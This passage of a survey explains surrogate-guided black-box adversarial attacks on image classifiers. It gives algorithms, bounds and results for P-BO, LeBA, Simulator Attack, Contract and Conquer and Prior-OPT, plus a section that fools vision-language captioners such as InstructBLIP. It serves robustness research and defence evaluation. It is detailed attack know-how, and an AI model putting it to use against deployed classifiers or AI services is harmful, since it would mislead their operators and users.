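The regret of a query is the gap between the highest loss within the budget and the loss at the queried image. P-BO's total regret over $T$ queries satisfies

$$R_T \le \|f - f_s\|_k \sqrt{\frac{8\,T\,\gamma_T}{\log(1+\sigma^{-2})}} .$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_k$ is large for functions that take large values or vary more sharply than expected under the kernel. The term $\gamma_T$ measures how much $T$ queries could reveal, and $\sigma$ is a noise level required for the proof; neither depends on the surrogate. The best of the $T$ queries has a regret of at most $R_T/T$, so halving the difference between the losses halves the bound on that regret. The theorem sets $\beta$ equal to the unknown $\|f - f_s\|_k$, but the experiments use $\beta = 3$, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the experiments.

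Without a surrogate, the bound has $\|f\|_k$ in place of $\|f - f_s\|_k$. A surrogate therefore improves the bound only if subtracting its loss leaves a function with a smaller norm, which is hard to achieve in high dimensions. The paper illustrates this with two linear losses whose gradients have the same length. Subtracting one from the other multiplies the norm by $\sqrt{2 - 2\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the alignment, so the surrogate helps only if $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5. At an alignment of 0.05, it makes the bound 38% worse.

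P-BO avoids this by multiplying the surrogate's loss by a weight $\lambda$. It chooses the value that makes the observed losses most likely, which for a fixed kernel is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{y_s^{\top} K^{-1} y}{y_s^{\top} K^{-1} y_s} .$$

This is a form of linear regression on answers the attacker already has, so unlike P-RGF's weight, it needs no separate queries to measure the alignment. P-BO first rescales both lists to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so $\lambda^*$ behaves roughly like a correlation between the two losses.

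In the linear example, the ideal weight is $\alpha$, and using it multiplies the norm by $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$. This never makes the bound worse, but an alignment of 0.05 improves the bound by only about 0.1%, and halving it would take an alignment of 0.87. The theory explains why the weight prevents harm, but it gives little reason to expect large savings from a weakly aligned surrogate.

### Queries on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

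The experiments used untargeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a limit of 1,000 queries. The surrogates were a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-152 on ImageNet. The table gives the success rate and the mean number of queries over successful attacks. On ImageNet, every attack except Square Attack searched on a coarse grid.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (CIFAR-10) | DenseNet-121 (CIFAR-10) | Inception v3 (ImageNet) | MobileNet-v2 (ImageNet) | ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) |
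|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 206, 94.2% | 216, 94.3% | 194, 76.8% | 95, 97.8% | 188, 71.0% |
| P-RGF | 55, 98.4% | 76, 95.8% | 194, 80.1% | 162, 87.5% | 236, 61.3% |
| Bayesian optimisation, no surrogate | 83, 99.6% | 93, 99.7% | 104, 94.1% | 102, 98.2% | 170, 86.7% |
| P-BO, λ fixed at 1 | 16, 99.9% | 25, 99.7% | 182, 85.4% | 193, 86.8% | 236, 67.5% |
| P-BO with λ* | 15, 100% | 19, 100% | 81, 94.4% | 94, 98.8% | 148, 88.2% |

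If each failure counts as 1,000 queries, the surrogate with its fitted weight cut the mean query count by at least 80% on CIFAR-10 but only by 11% to 16% on ImageNet. Most of P-BO's lead over P-RGF on ImageNet therefore comes from Bayesian optimisation, not from a better use of the surrogate. With the weight fixed at 1, the surrogate did more harm than good on ImageNet, which is possible according to the theory. The fitted weight $\lambda^*$ was also lower on ImageNet, at about 0.4 after five rounds compared with about 0.8 on CIFAR-10, and was lowest for ViT-B/16, the target least like the surrogate.

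On CIFAR-10, P-BO needed a median of 11 queries for every target. Since it uses its first ten queries on random perturbations, the first non-random query was usually enough. A plain transfer attack might have fooled many of these targets with one query.

Two comparisons separate the effect of the opening guess from that of the later corrections. When P-BO kept attacking the surrogate without using feedback from the target, only 39.8% of its attacks on Inception v3 succeeded, though the successful ones took a median of two queries. The rival method π-BO gives Bayesian optimisation only the location of the surrogate's best adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, its median query counts were 11 or 12, about the same as P-BO's, but its means were 49 to 78, compared with 14 to 19 for P-BO. The surrogate's full loss was therefore most useful on images where the opening guess failed, which is good evidence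 that the loss contains more than one promising location.

The choice of surrogate made little difference on ImageNet, where a Swin transformer did about as well as ResNet-152. It mattered more on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained surrogate raised P-BO's mean query count on ordinary targets to between 59 and 66. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, P-BO averaged 33 to 55 queries and succeeded at least 97% of the time, while Bayesian optimisation alone averaged 223 to 244 and succeeded 74% to 83% of the time.

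P-BO also worked on vision-language models, which describe images in words. The test used 120 captioned photographs, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and one such model, MiniGPT-4, as the surrogate. An attack succeeded if the target's caption no longer contained a chosen word for the main object, or anything close to it. P-BO succeeded on 95.8% of images for InstructBLIP, 90.8% for mPLUG-Owl and 96.7% for VPGTrans, using 13 to 27 queries on average. Without the surrogate, success ranged from 45.8% to 79.2%. The median on InstructBLIP was again 11 queries, so transfer from MiniGPT-4 probably accounted for much of the success.

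Results for Bayesian optimisation also depend heavily on how it is implemented. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) found that a standard version needed an average of 2,563 queries to fool a CIFAR-10 network, even with an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation budget of 0.2, more than six times that in the P-BO tests. The version in those tests averaged 81 to 93 queries. GRAPE's own method, which uses a Gaussian process to estimate the gradient at the current image, averaged 341. Modelling the loss over the whole region is therefore not always better than concentrating on the local gradient. GRAPE could also use a surrogate's loss as its prior mean, because its formulas allow any differentiable function, although Suwandi and Yin did not try this.

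### Training the surrogate on the target's answers

P-BO keeps the surrogate's weights fixed and stores its corrections in a separate model, which starts over with each image. If the attacker retrains the surrogate instead, what the surrogate learns from one image can help with the next.

In *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) first built SimBA++, a strong attack that uses a fixed surrogate and alternates between two kinds of step. In a transfer step, it runs ten rounds of a transfer attack on the surrogate, queries the target once, and keeps the result if it lowers the target's confidence in the correct label. It then makes small local changes for about 20 rounds. For each change, it picks a pixel value at random, favouring those with large surrogate gradients, and tries a blurred spot there, first brighter and then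 darker.

LeBA, the learning version, stores the results of the local changes and updates the surrogate after every 24. Suppose a change $\Delta$ to the image moves the target's probability for the correct label from $P$ to $P'$. For a small change, the difference in log-probability is roughly the slope of the target along $\Delta$. LeBA therefore trains the surrogate to reduce

$$\big(g_s^{\top}\Delta - c\,(\log P' - \log P)\big)^2 ,$$

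where $g_s$ is the gradient of the surrogate's own log-probability and $c$ corrects for a difference in scale between the networks. A second term, with a weight of 0.01, pulls the surrogate's probability towards the target's. The updates use only past queries, but each requires differentiating the surrogate's gradient with respect to its weights, which takes more computation than ordinary training.

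The table gives the mean number of queries on ImageNet, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and an $\ell_2$ budget of about 16. Each failure counts as 10,000 queries. SimBA+ uses the surrogate only to choose pixels.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 1,075 | 910 | 423 | 2,195 |
| SimBA+ | 892 | 745 | 366 | 1,892 |
| SimBA++ | 373 | 197 | 176 | 952 |
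| LeBA | 302 | 189 | 155 | 837 |
| Square Attack | 410 | 421 | 142 | 1,146 |

Adding transfer steps cut queries by 50% to 74%, and training the surrogate saved a further 4% to 19%. The gain from training was smallest on ResNet-50, which already resembled the surrogate. Running 15 rounds of the transfer attack each time instead of 10 reduced LeBA's mean query count on Inception v3 from 302 to 262, a saving more than half as large as the one from training.

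Most of the reduction in queries from training came from matching slopes. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, successful attacks averaged 296 queries without training, 277 when LeBA matched only the probabilities, 258 when it matched only the slopes, and 244 when it matched both. Leaving the surrogate fixed and training a second network to correct its gradient brought the mean down only to 287.

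The updated surrogate also helped on new images. After attacking 1,000 images, Yang and colleagues froze the surrogate and used it to attack 1,000 others. Compared with the original surrogate, it cut mean queries by 17% on Inception v3, 12% on ResNet-50 and 2% on VGG-16. Attacking the first set had taken roughly 300,000 queries on Inception v3. LeBA is thus most useful for attacking many images on the same target, because an attack on a single image might finish before the first update or after only a few.

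The benefit also depends on the starting surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate for Inception v3, training slightly raised the success rate, but the mean query count over successful attacks stayed at about 337. Query counts can also be low without updating the surrogate, as GFCS's lower medians showed.

### Replacing the target with a simulator

LeBA uses the surrogate to generate candidate changes but tests every one on the target. Simulator Attack instead sends most of its queries to a stand-in network. *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Ma, Chen and Yong, 2020) prepares this network by running the Bandits attack against 14 to 16 other networks and recording the queries and outputs.

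Meta-learning then trains the surrogate to adapt quickly from a few examples. Each training task contains 100 consecutive pairs of queries from one attack. The surrogate takes 12 training steps on the first 50 pairs, then predicts the answers to the last 50. The error in those predictions is used to adjust the surrogate's starting weights for the next task. Training takes 72 hours on one graphics card for each dataset but requires no queries to the target.

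The attack follows Bandits. It queries the target twice per round for the first ten rounds, then only in every fifth round, which cuts the average number of queries per round by a factor of five. It uses the surrogate in the remaining rounds and trains it for a few steps whenever the target returns new outputs.

In untargeted $\ell_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10, Simulator Attack averaged 34 to 92 queries, compared with 66 to 151 for Bandits. The largest reduction in the tests on undefended networks was a little over twofold, far less than the several orders of magnitude claimed in the abstract.

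Meta-learning also accounted for only a small part of the saving in queries. On a PyramidNet, Bandits averaged 151 queries and Simulator Attack 92. Simulator Attack averaged 102 when its stand-in had ordinary training instead, and 105 when the stand-in started with random weights. An untrained network adapted during the attack therefore produced more than three quarters of the saving. The attack moves the image in every round, whether it queries the target or the stand-in, so much of the benefit may come simply from taking more steps per query to the target.

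Errors in the surrogate can also make attacks fail. In untargeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks on the PyramidNet, Simulator Attack used a mean of 779 queries, compared with 1,015 for Bandits, but its success rate was 96.5% rather than 99.6%. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, Bandits has a slightly lower mean. On two wide residual networks, the saving shrinks to about 3%. Simulator Attack did better in targeted $\ell_2$ attacks on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, where it used 25% to 30% fewer queries than Bandits and succeeded more often.

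### Contract and Conquer

None of these attacks guarantees success. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, prove that a surrogate trained on the target's answers will lead to an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds, provided that certain conditions hold. Their attack, CAC, works as follows:

1. Query the target on the original image and 299 similar ones, and train a small network on the answers.
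2. Find an adversarial example for this surrogate and submit it to the target.
3. If the target is not fooled, add the image and the target's answer to the training data.
4. Shrink the search region around that image, retrain the surrogate and try again.

The region's new radius is $t$ times the distance between the last two attempts, with $t = 0.99$ in the experiments. The guarantee requires three things in every round. The surrogate must agree with the target on every training image, with its top probability ahead of the next by more than some fixed margin $2c$. Its outputs must never change faster than a fixed rate $G$. And the attacker must find an adversarial example for the surrogate inside the current region. If the initial region has radius $r$, CAC then succeeds after at most about

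$$\frac{\ln(Gr/c)}{\ln(1/t)}$$

rounds. The proof works by contradiction. Once two successive attempts are closer together than $c/G$, the surrogate must give them the same label. But the surrogate has learned the target's label for the earlier attempt, and it misclassifies the later one. The target must therefore have misclassified the earlier attempt already.

This does not guarantee an adversarial example for every target. If the target classifies everything in the region correctly, no adversarial example exists there, so one of the conditions must eventually fail. During the attack, the attacker can check whether the surrogate fits its training data and can still be fooled, but cannot know beforehand that both will remain true. Chistyakova and Pautov assume that an adversarial example for the surrogate is found in every round, and they name this as an assumption to weaken in future work.

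The guarantee may also require many queries. With $t = 0.99$ and $Gr/c = 100$, it allows about 460 rounds. The main experiments were limited to 500 queries, and the initial training set used 300 of them. Even with one query per round, the remaining 200 would cover the guarantee only if $Gr/c$ were below about 7.5. In practice, CAC generates ten adversarial examples per round.

On ImageNet, CAC fooled a ResNet-50 on all 100 test images using only the model's output labels, with an average of 488 queries. The average $\ell_\infty$ perturbation was 0.153, smaller than any competing method's. But it was larger than the stated search radius of 0.125, so the experiment cannot have followed the theorem's setting exactly. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 that returned scores, CAC averaged 291 queries and a perturbation of 0.056. P-BO averaged 15 queries on the same architecture with perturbations limited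 to 0.031.

These counts overstate what CAC needs for one success, because it uses any remaining queries to look for a closer adversarial example. It still needs the target to label 300 images before the first attempt, far more than P-BO's ten random queries. CAC also retrains its surrogate for 100 passes in every round. However, it can build a surrogate from the target's labels alone.

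## Using a surrogate when the target returns only labels

In a score-based attack, almost every query is informative, because nearly any change to the image moves the target's scores a little. A label, however, changes only when the image crosses a decision boundary, the surface between two of the target's classes. If an attacker nudges a correctly classified photograph in 50 random directions, the target will usually return the same label all 50 times, which gives the attacker no information about the gradient. Many commercial services return only labels, and so does a person asked to name what a picture shows.

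Hard-label attacks therefore work at the decision boundary. The attacker starts with an image that the target already misclassifies, even if it looks very different from the original, and moves it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label. In a targeted attack, the starting image can be an ordinary photograph of the target class. Because the attacker has a misclassified image throughout, papers usually report the size of the perturbation after a fixed number of queries.

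Labels are enough to measure how far away the boundary is in a given direction. For a direction $\theta$ from the original image $x$, the ray distance is the shortest distance at which the target's answer becomes wrong:

$$r(\theta) = \inf\left\{t > 0 : C\!\left(x + t\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) \neq y\right\}.$$

In a targeted attack, the model must output the target class. The attacker finds $r(\theta)$ by binary search, repeatedly querying the midpoint between a correctly classified point on the ray and a misclassified one. Narrowing an interval of length 50 to 0.0001 takes 19 queries.

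The ray distance usually changes smoothly as the direction turns, so the attacker can minimise it by following an estimated gradient. But measuring each distance takes around 20 queries instead of one, so an RGF estimate from 50 random directions would need about 1,000.

### Biased Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack, an early hard-label method, does not use these measurements. In each round, it takes a small random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original unchanged, then a step towards the original. It keeps the result if the target still gives the wrong label. Most sideways steps achieve little, and the attack typically needs hundreds of thousands of queries.

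Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, made the sideways steps less random in three ways. They replaced independent pixel noise with Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics. They added a mask that enlarges the step wherever the current image differs most from the original. Finally, they pulled each step towards a surrogate's gradient. The attacker computes this gradient slightly closer to the original, where the classification should still be correct, and removes the part that points along the line to the original. If $p$ is the resulting unit vector and $\eta$ a random unit step, the new step is

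$$(1-w)\,\eta + w\,p ,$$

rescaled to the usual length. The attacker fixes the weight $w$ in advance.

They tested every combination in targeted attacks on Inception v3, using 1,000 ImageNet images. An attack counted as successful once the $\ell_2$ norm of its perturbation fell below 25.89, which is the norm of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 0.05. The table gives success rates at three query counts.

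| Biases in use | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| Surrogate | 19% | 29% | 38% |
| Mask | 22% | 35% | 44% |
| Mask and surrogate | 26% | 38% | 49% |
| Perlin noise | 31% | 47% | 57% |
| Perlin noise and surrogate | 32% | 50% | 60% |
| Perlin noise and mask | 46% | 72% | 80% |
| All three | 48% | 69% | 85% |

The surrogate helped least of the three biases. Adding it to Perlin noise and the mask, which require no second model, raised the final success rate by five percentage points but cut the median number of queries only from 5,485 to 5,432. At 10,000 queries, the attack did slightly worse with the surrogate than without it.

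Brunner and colleagues suggest that their surrogate was too weak. They had deliberately used an ordinary pretrained Inception-ResNet-v2, and a plain transfer attack from it succeeded on only 9% of the images. Their entry in a 2018 competition supports this explanation. It attacked robust networks using two surrogates, one of them adversarially trained. With 1,000 queries per image, Perlin noise reduced the median perturbation from 20.2 to 15.1, and adding the surrogates reduced it to 9.5. But the competition used smaller images and different targets, and the entry had no mask, so the better surrogates may not fully explain the better result.

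The fixed weight is a weakness too. At $w = 0.3$, every step has a cosine of about 0.39 with the surrogate's direction $p$, however good or bad that direction is. If the alignment between $p$ and the direction leading deeper into the wrong class is −0.01, then on a 299 by 299 image with plain Gaussian noise and a flat boundary, only about 1% of steps point the right way, compared with half if the attacker ignored the surrogate. At an alignment of +0.01, about 99% do. The attack never tests $p$ on its own, so the attacker cannot tell which case applies. Brunner and colleagues recommend a lower weight when transfer is poor, but the attacker has to know beforehand that it is poor.

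### A surrogate gradient for the ray distance

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* introduces two later attacks, Prior-Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT, which use queries to check the surrogate's direction at every step. Both minimise the ray distance, so they need the gradient of the surrogate's own ray distance, $r_s(\theta)$. Backpropagation cannot compute this gradient directly because $r_s(\theta)$ is found by binary search, which is not differentiable.

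The solution is a differentiable stand-in. Let $M$ be the surrogate's margin, its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other. The margin is positive where the surrogate is right and zero at its boundary. The attacker runs a binary search on the surrogate along the current direction $\theta_0$, which costs no queries to the target, and then holds the resulting length $r_0 = r_s(\theta_0)$ fixed:

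$$h(\theta) = M\!\left(x + r_0\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right).$$

If turning the ray slightly makes $h$ negative, the point at length $r_0$ already lies beyond the boundary, so the boundary has moved closer. If $h$ becomes positive, the boundary has moved away. Differentiating the condition that the margin is zero at the crossing gives

$$\nabla r_s(\theta_0) = -\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta_0)}{\partial M/\partial t} ,$$

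where $t$ is distance along the ray. The margin shrinks as the ray approaches the boundary, so the denominator is negative and the two gradients point the same way. The attacker needs only the direction, which ordinary backpropagation through $h$ provides.

Targeted attacks complicate this, because a ray that reaches the target class on the target model may miss it on the surrogate. Rays rarely reach a chosen class by chance. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested rays on ImageNet that change every pixel value by the same amount, with signs chosen to move towards a photograph of the target class. Only 10% of them reached that class, compared with 0.5% when the photograph showed another class. When the ray misses the target class on the surrogate, Prior-OPT instead uses whatever wrong class the surrogate predicts just beyond the target model's boundary or, failing that, the first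 wrong class along the ray. The resulting gradient describes the boundary of a class other than the attacker's target.

### One query for a sign, twenty for a slope

Estimating the target's gradient also requires avoiding the binary searches. *Sign-OPT* (2019) uses one query to check whether a nearby direction is better or worse than the current one. The attacker turns the ray by a small amount $\sigma u$ and queries the point at the old distance $r(\theta)$. The boundary is closer in the new direction if the target misclassifies this point, and further away if it classifies it correctly. The gradient estimate is the sum of $s_i u_i$ over $q$ random directions, where $s_i$ is $-1$ if the boundary is closer and $+1$ if it is further away.

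Discarding the sizes of the slopes costs surprisingly little. With perpendicular random directions, the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

$$\frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1) + 1\right),$$

compared with $q/D$ when the attacker knows every slope exactly. Signs therefore keep about 64% of the accuracy for around a twentieth of the queries.

This bargain works because random directions are all about equally good. A surrogate's direction may be far better than any of them, and Prior-Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT differ in whether they allow for that. Let $v$ be the surrogate's gradient, scaled to unit length, and let the $q-1$ random directions be perpendicular to it. Prior-Sign-OPT treats $v$ like any other direction, spending one query on its sign:

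$$\hat g = s_v\, v + \sum_{i=1}^{q-1} s_i u_i .$$

Prior-OPT first combines the random directions into a single unit vector $\bar u$, using their signs. It then measures the slopes along $v$ and $\bar u$ by binary search and uses them as weights:

$$\hat g = (v^{\top}\nabla r)\, v + (\bar u^{\top}\nabla r)\, \bar u .$$

This approximates the projection estimator from score-based attacks with two binary searches instead of $q$, and a useless $v$ again almost drops out.

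Here $\alpha$ is the cosine between the gradients of the two networks' ray distances. When $D$ is large, the expected cosines with the target's gradient are approximately:

$$\text{Sign-OPT:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi D}}$$

$$\text{Prior-Sign-OPT:}\quad \frac{1}{\sqrt q}\left(|\alpha| + (q-1)\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi D}}\right)$$

$$\text{Prior-OPT:}\quad \sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\,\frac{2(q-1)}{\pi D}}$$

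For a 299 by 299 image, 200 directions and an alignment of 0.05, the random directions contribute 0.00047 to Prior-OPT's squared cosine and the surrogate contributes $0.05^2$, or 0.0025. The sum is 0.00297, and its square root is about 0.055. The table compares the three estimators at other alignments.

| Alignment α | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
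| 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.201 |

At an alignment of 0.05, the surrogate makes Prior-OPT's estimate 2.5 times as accurate but improves Prior-Sign-OPT's by only 16%, because Prior-Sign-OPT gives the surrogate's much better direction the same weight as each of the other 199. On small images, equal weighting can even make a good surrogate harmful. With 200 directions on a 32 by 32 colour image, a perfect surrogate would give Prior-Sign-OPT a cosine of 0.07, whereas Sign-OPT reaches 0.20 without a surrogate. By the paper's calculation, Prior-Sign-OPT falls behind Sign-OPT once the alignment exceeds about 0.61.

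In theory, Prior-OPT beats Sign-OPT when $\alpha^2$ exceeds about $2/(\pi D)$, which is an alignment of 0.0015 on the larger image. That comparison gives both attacks the same number of directions and doesn't count the queries used by the binary searches. If each search takes 20 queries, Prior-OPT uses 239 queries per estimate, 39 more than Sign-OPT. If Sign-OPT uses another 39 queries for more random directions, the break-even alignment rises to about 0.01. The break-even alignment was 0.0019 for the projection estimator with scores, so a surrogate must be about five times better aligned to be worth using when the target returns only labels.

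### Results on undefended ImageNet networks

The experiments used 1,000 images and 200 directions per estimate. For Inception-v4, the first surrogate was Inception-ResNet-v2 and the second was Xception. For Swin, the first was ResNet-50 and the second was ConViT, a transformer with some of the built-in structure of a convolutional network. The table shows the mean $\ell_2$ perturbation in untargeted attacks after 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 queries. Its figures come from the follow-up paper *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*.

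| Attack | Inception-v4 | Swin |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 / 23.3 / 8.8 | 53.4 / 26.4 / 9.9 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT, one surrogate | 42.4 / 17.2 / 5.8 | 52.9 / 26.2 / 9.3 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT, two surrogates | 37.1 / 12.6 / 4.2 | 43.1 / 18.0 / 6.3 |
| Prior-OPT, one surrogate | 18.1 / 6.8 / 4.0 | 39.5 / 20.3 / 9.6 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 13.4 / 4.5 / 3.1 | 18.0 / 8.7 / 4.9 |

On Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with one surrogate needed between 3,000 and 4,000 queries to reach the perturbation size that Sign-OPT reached after 10,000. Prior-Sign-OPT gained much less than Prior-OPT early on, as its equal weighting of directions would suggest, but had almost caught up by the end.

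Adding ConViT as a second surrogate made a large difference on Swin, mostly because ConViT was a better match than ResNet-50. After 10,000 queries, Prior-OPT's mean perturbation was 9.6 with ResNet-50 alone, 5.6 with ConViT alone and 4.9 with both. Adding three more transformers lowered it to 2.6. On ResNet-101, which closely resembles ResNet-50, one surrogate cut the mean from 4.8 to 2.2, and five lowered it only to 1.6.

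Surrogates trained only on ImageNet also helped against CLIP, which was trained very differently. CLIP learns to match images with captions from the internet, and it can classify ImageNet images by choosing the class name that fits best. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had brought 19% of its perturbations below 12.3, the usual threshold for images of this size. Prior-OPT reached 51% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 59% with ConViT and 90% with five surrogates. The test images were ones that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly, which may have favoured transfer.

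An attacker can also use a surrogate once, to choose the first direction. Starting Prior-OPT from a transferred perturbation instead of the best of 100 random directions raised its success rate after 1,000 queries from 18% to 65% on Inception-v4, and from 42% to 95% on ResNet-101. By 10,000 queries on Inception-v4, however, the transferred start gave a larger mean perturbation than the random one (4.5 versus 4.0). A good starting direction therefore matters most to an attacker with few queries. The experiments did not include Sign-OPT from the same transferred start, so they do not measure how much the surrogate's later gradients add to a good start.

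### When the surrogate is poor

An attack that searches only in directions supplied by a poor surrogate can get stuck. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* tested this by removing the random directions from Prior-OPT in targeted attacks on GC ViT, a transformer. With a ResNet-50 surrogate as the only source of directions, the mean perturbation was 53.7 after 1,000 queries and still 53.4 after 20,000. With the random directions restored, the mean after 20,000 queries was 12.9, slightly better than Sign-OPT's 13.2.

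Measuring the surrogate's slope prevents this failure but takes queries. In untargeted attacks on a vision transformer with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Prior-OPT was ahead of Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries (22.7 against 25.3) but behind after 10,000 (5.2 against 4.6). Sign-OPT had passed 5.2 about 1,400 queries earlier, after roughly 8,600. Two binary searches of 20 queries per estimate would cause about this much delay, which suggests that ResNet-50 had stopped giving useful directions by then and Prior-OPT was still using queries to check them. Prior-Sign-OPT, which uses only one query for the surrogate's direction, finished closer to Sign-OPT, at 4.9.

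The same reversal is stronger in targeted attacks. On Inception-v4 with one surrogate, the mean perturbations after 2,000 queries were 49.8 for Prior-OPT, 55.4 for Prior-Sign-OPT and 65.2 for Sign-OPT. After 20,000 queries, Prior-OPT had the largest at 19.8, compared with 16.3 for Sign-OPT and 11.7 for Prior-Sign-OPT. The paper suggests that when alignment is weak, the binary searches help too little to justify the queries they use. But those queries can't explain the whole gap. On the vision transformer, Prior-OPT with two surrogates finished at 12.7 after 20,000 queries, worse than Sign-OPT's 10.1 after 15,000, and three binary searches per estimate should not use up the 5,000-query difference. The substitute classes may be part of the problem, since they can give the attack a gradient for the wrong boundary.

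Another possibility is that Prior-OPT gets stuck in a direction that small turns cannot improve. The follow-up attack, PARS-OPT, adds momentum by estimating the gradient slightly ahead, at a point that combines the current direction with past movement. With the same surrogate, this lowered the final targeted figure on Inception-v4 from 19.8 to 13.7. But the version with momentum and no surrogate did better still, at 12.7.

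As in score-based attacks, a surrogate helps less when the random directions are drawn on a coarse grid. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* tested a grid of 56 by 56 squares with three colour channels. With this grid, the momentum attack's final perturbation in targeted attacks on Inception-v4 was 7.4 without a surrogate, 7.8 with one and 8.3 with two. On Swin, the figures were 3.8, 4.3 and 4.8. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, the grid alone cut the final perturbation from 9.3 to 3.9, and adding two surrogates lowered it to 3.5. The two surrogates without the grid reached 3.1, the best result in that comparison.

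## How much surrogates save against robust targets

Most of the query savings described so far come from attacks on undefended networks. Against a robust model, many attacks fail even with tens of thousands of queries, so a surrogate's effect on the success rate matters as much as its effect on the query count.

An attack can fail on an image for two reasons. The image may have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, or it may have one that the attack doesn't find before the queries run out. If $e$ is the share of images that have an adversarial example and $c$ is the share of those on which the attack finds one, the success rate is

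$$s = e\,c .$$

A surrogate can raise $c$, but it cannot change $e$.

### How adversarial training affects the search

Nobody can measure $e$ exactly for a large network, but a strong white-box attack gives a lower bound. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 ImageNet networks against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, then attacked each with 20 steps of projected gradient ascent. Their DenseNet-121 classified 63.5% of clean images correctly. The attack lowered this to 33.3% with a budget of 2/255 and to 8.1% with 5/255. Of the images the network had originally classified correctly, the attack therefore fooled it on about 48% at the smaller budget and 87% at the larger one.

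If a black-box attack succeeded on 45% of images at 2/255, a surrogate could add almost nothing, but an attack with the same success rate at 5/255 would miss about half of the vulnerable images. The white-box attack used to estimate how many images are vulnerable must also be strong. MIG, which Awad and colleagues use because its perturbations transfer well, left the same DenseNet-121 correct on 16.6% of images at 5/255, twice as many as projected gradient ascent did.

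Adversarial training also makes the remaining adversarial examples harder to find, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that the target's loss is linear around an image and has to rise by $M$ before the answer changes. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best possible perturbation raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla f\|$. Define

$$R = \frac{\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f\|}{M} .$$

An adversarial example exists if $R$ is at least 1. But to succeed, a perturbation that only roughly follows the gradient must have a cosine similarity of at least $1/R$ with the gradient.

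Very small perturbations change an ordinary network's prediction, so $R$ is large. If $R$ is 50, a cosine of 0.02 is enough. Adversarial training lowers $R$. If $R$ falls to 1.5, the image still has an adversarial example, but the attack needs a cosine of 0.67. The table gives the approximate number of queries the projection estimator would need on a 299 by 299 colour image.

| Alignment of the surrogate | Queries if R = 50 | Queries if R = 1.5 |
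|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | 107 | 119,200 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 118,800 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 104,500 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 35,400 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

These figures are only illustrative, because real losses curve and a coarse grid greatly reduces the number of dimensions to search. Still, they show how a surrogate with an alignment of 0.05 can remove nearly the whole search on an ordinary network and save almost nothing on a robust one. Attacks on robust networks usually fail instead of just taking longer, perhaps because the number of queries needed can far exceed any normal limit.

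### Defences that hide gradients

Some defences make adversarial examples harder to find without removing many of them. Cheng and colleagues tested P-RGF against three defences that process the image before classification. JPEG compression discards fine detail, randomisation resizes and pads the image at random, and the guided denoiser is a network trained to remove adversarial noise. The first two used an ordinary Inception v3 as the classifier.

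The attacks had an $\ell_2$ budget of about 16 and a limit of 10,000 queries. P-RGF used a smoothed version of the surrogate's gradient, which works better against defences. The table gives the success rate and the mean number of queries over successful attacks.

| Attack | JPEG compression | Randomisation | Guided denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF (no surrogate) | 41.5%, 3,126 | 19.5%, 3,259 | 50.3%, 3,569 |
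| P-RGF | 61.4%, 2,419 | 60.4%, 2,153 | 51.4%, 2,858 |
| RGF on the coarse grid | 70.4%, 2,828 | 54.9%, 2,819 | 83.7%, 2,230 |
| P-RGF on the coarse grid | 81.1%, 2,120 | 82.3%, 1,816 | 89.6%, 1,784 |

Without a defence, RGF succeeded on 97.7% of images for Inception v3. Randomisation cut this to 19.5%, but P-RGF on the coarse grid still fooled the defended network on 82.3% of images. Most of RGF's failures therefore came from its search rather than from a lack of adversarial examples. Every attack in the column may owe some of its successes to chance, because a randomised classifier can give a wrong answer at random and an attack can make thousands of queries.

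RGF probably fails because its queries are too close together, so it has to estimate each slope from a tiny change in the loss. Random resizing changes the loss even when the attacker submits the same image twice, and the rounding in JPEG compression can erase a small change or turn it into a jump. The slope along a surrogate's gradient is much larger, so it is more likely to stand out from the noise.

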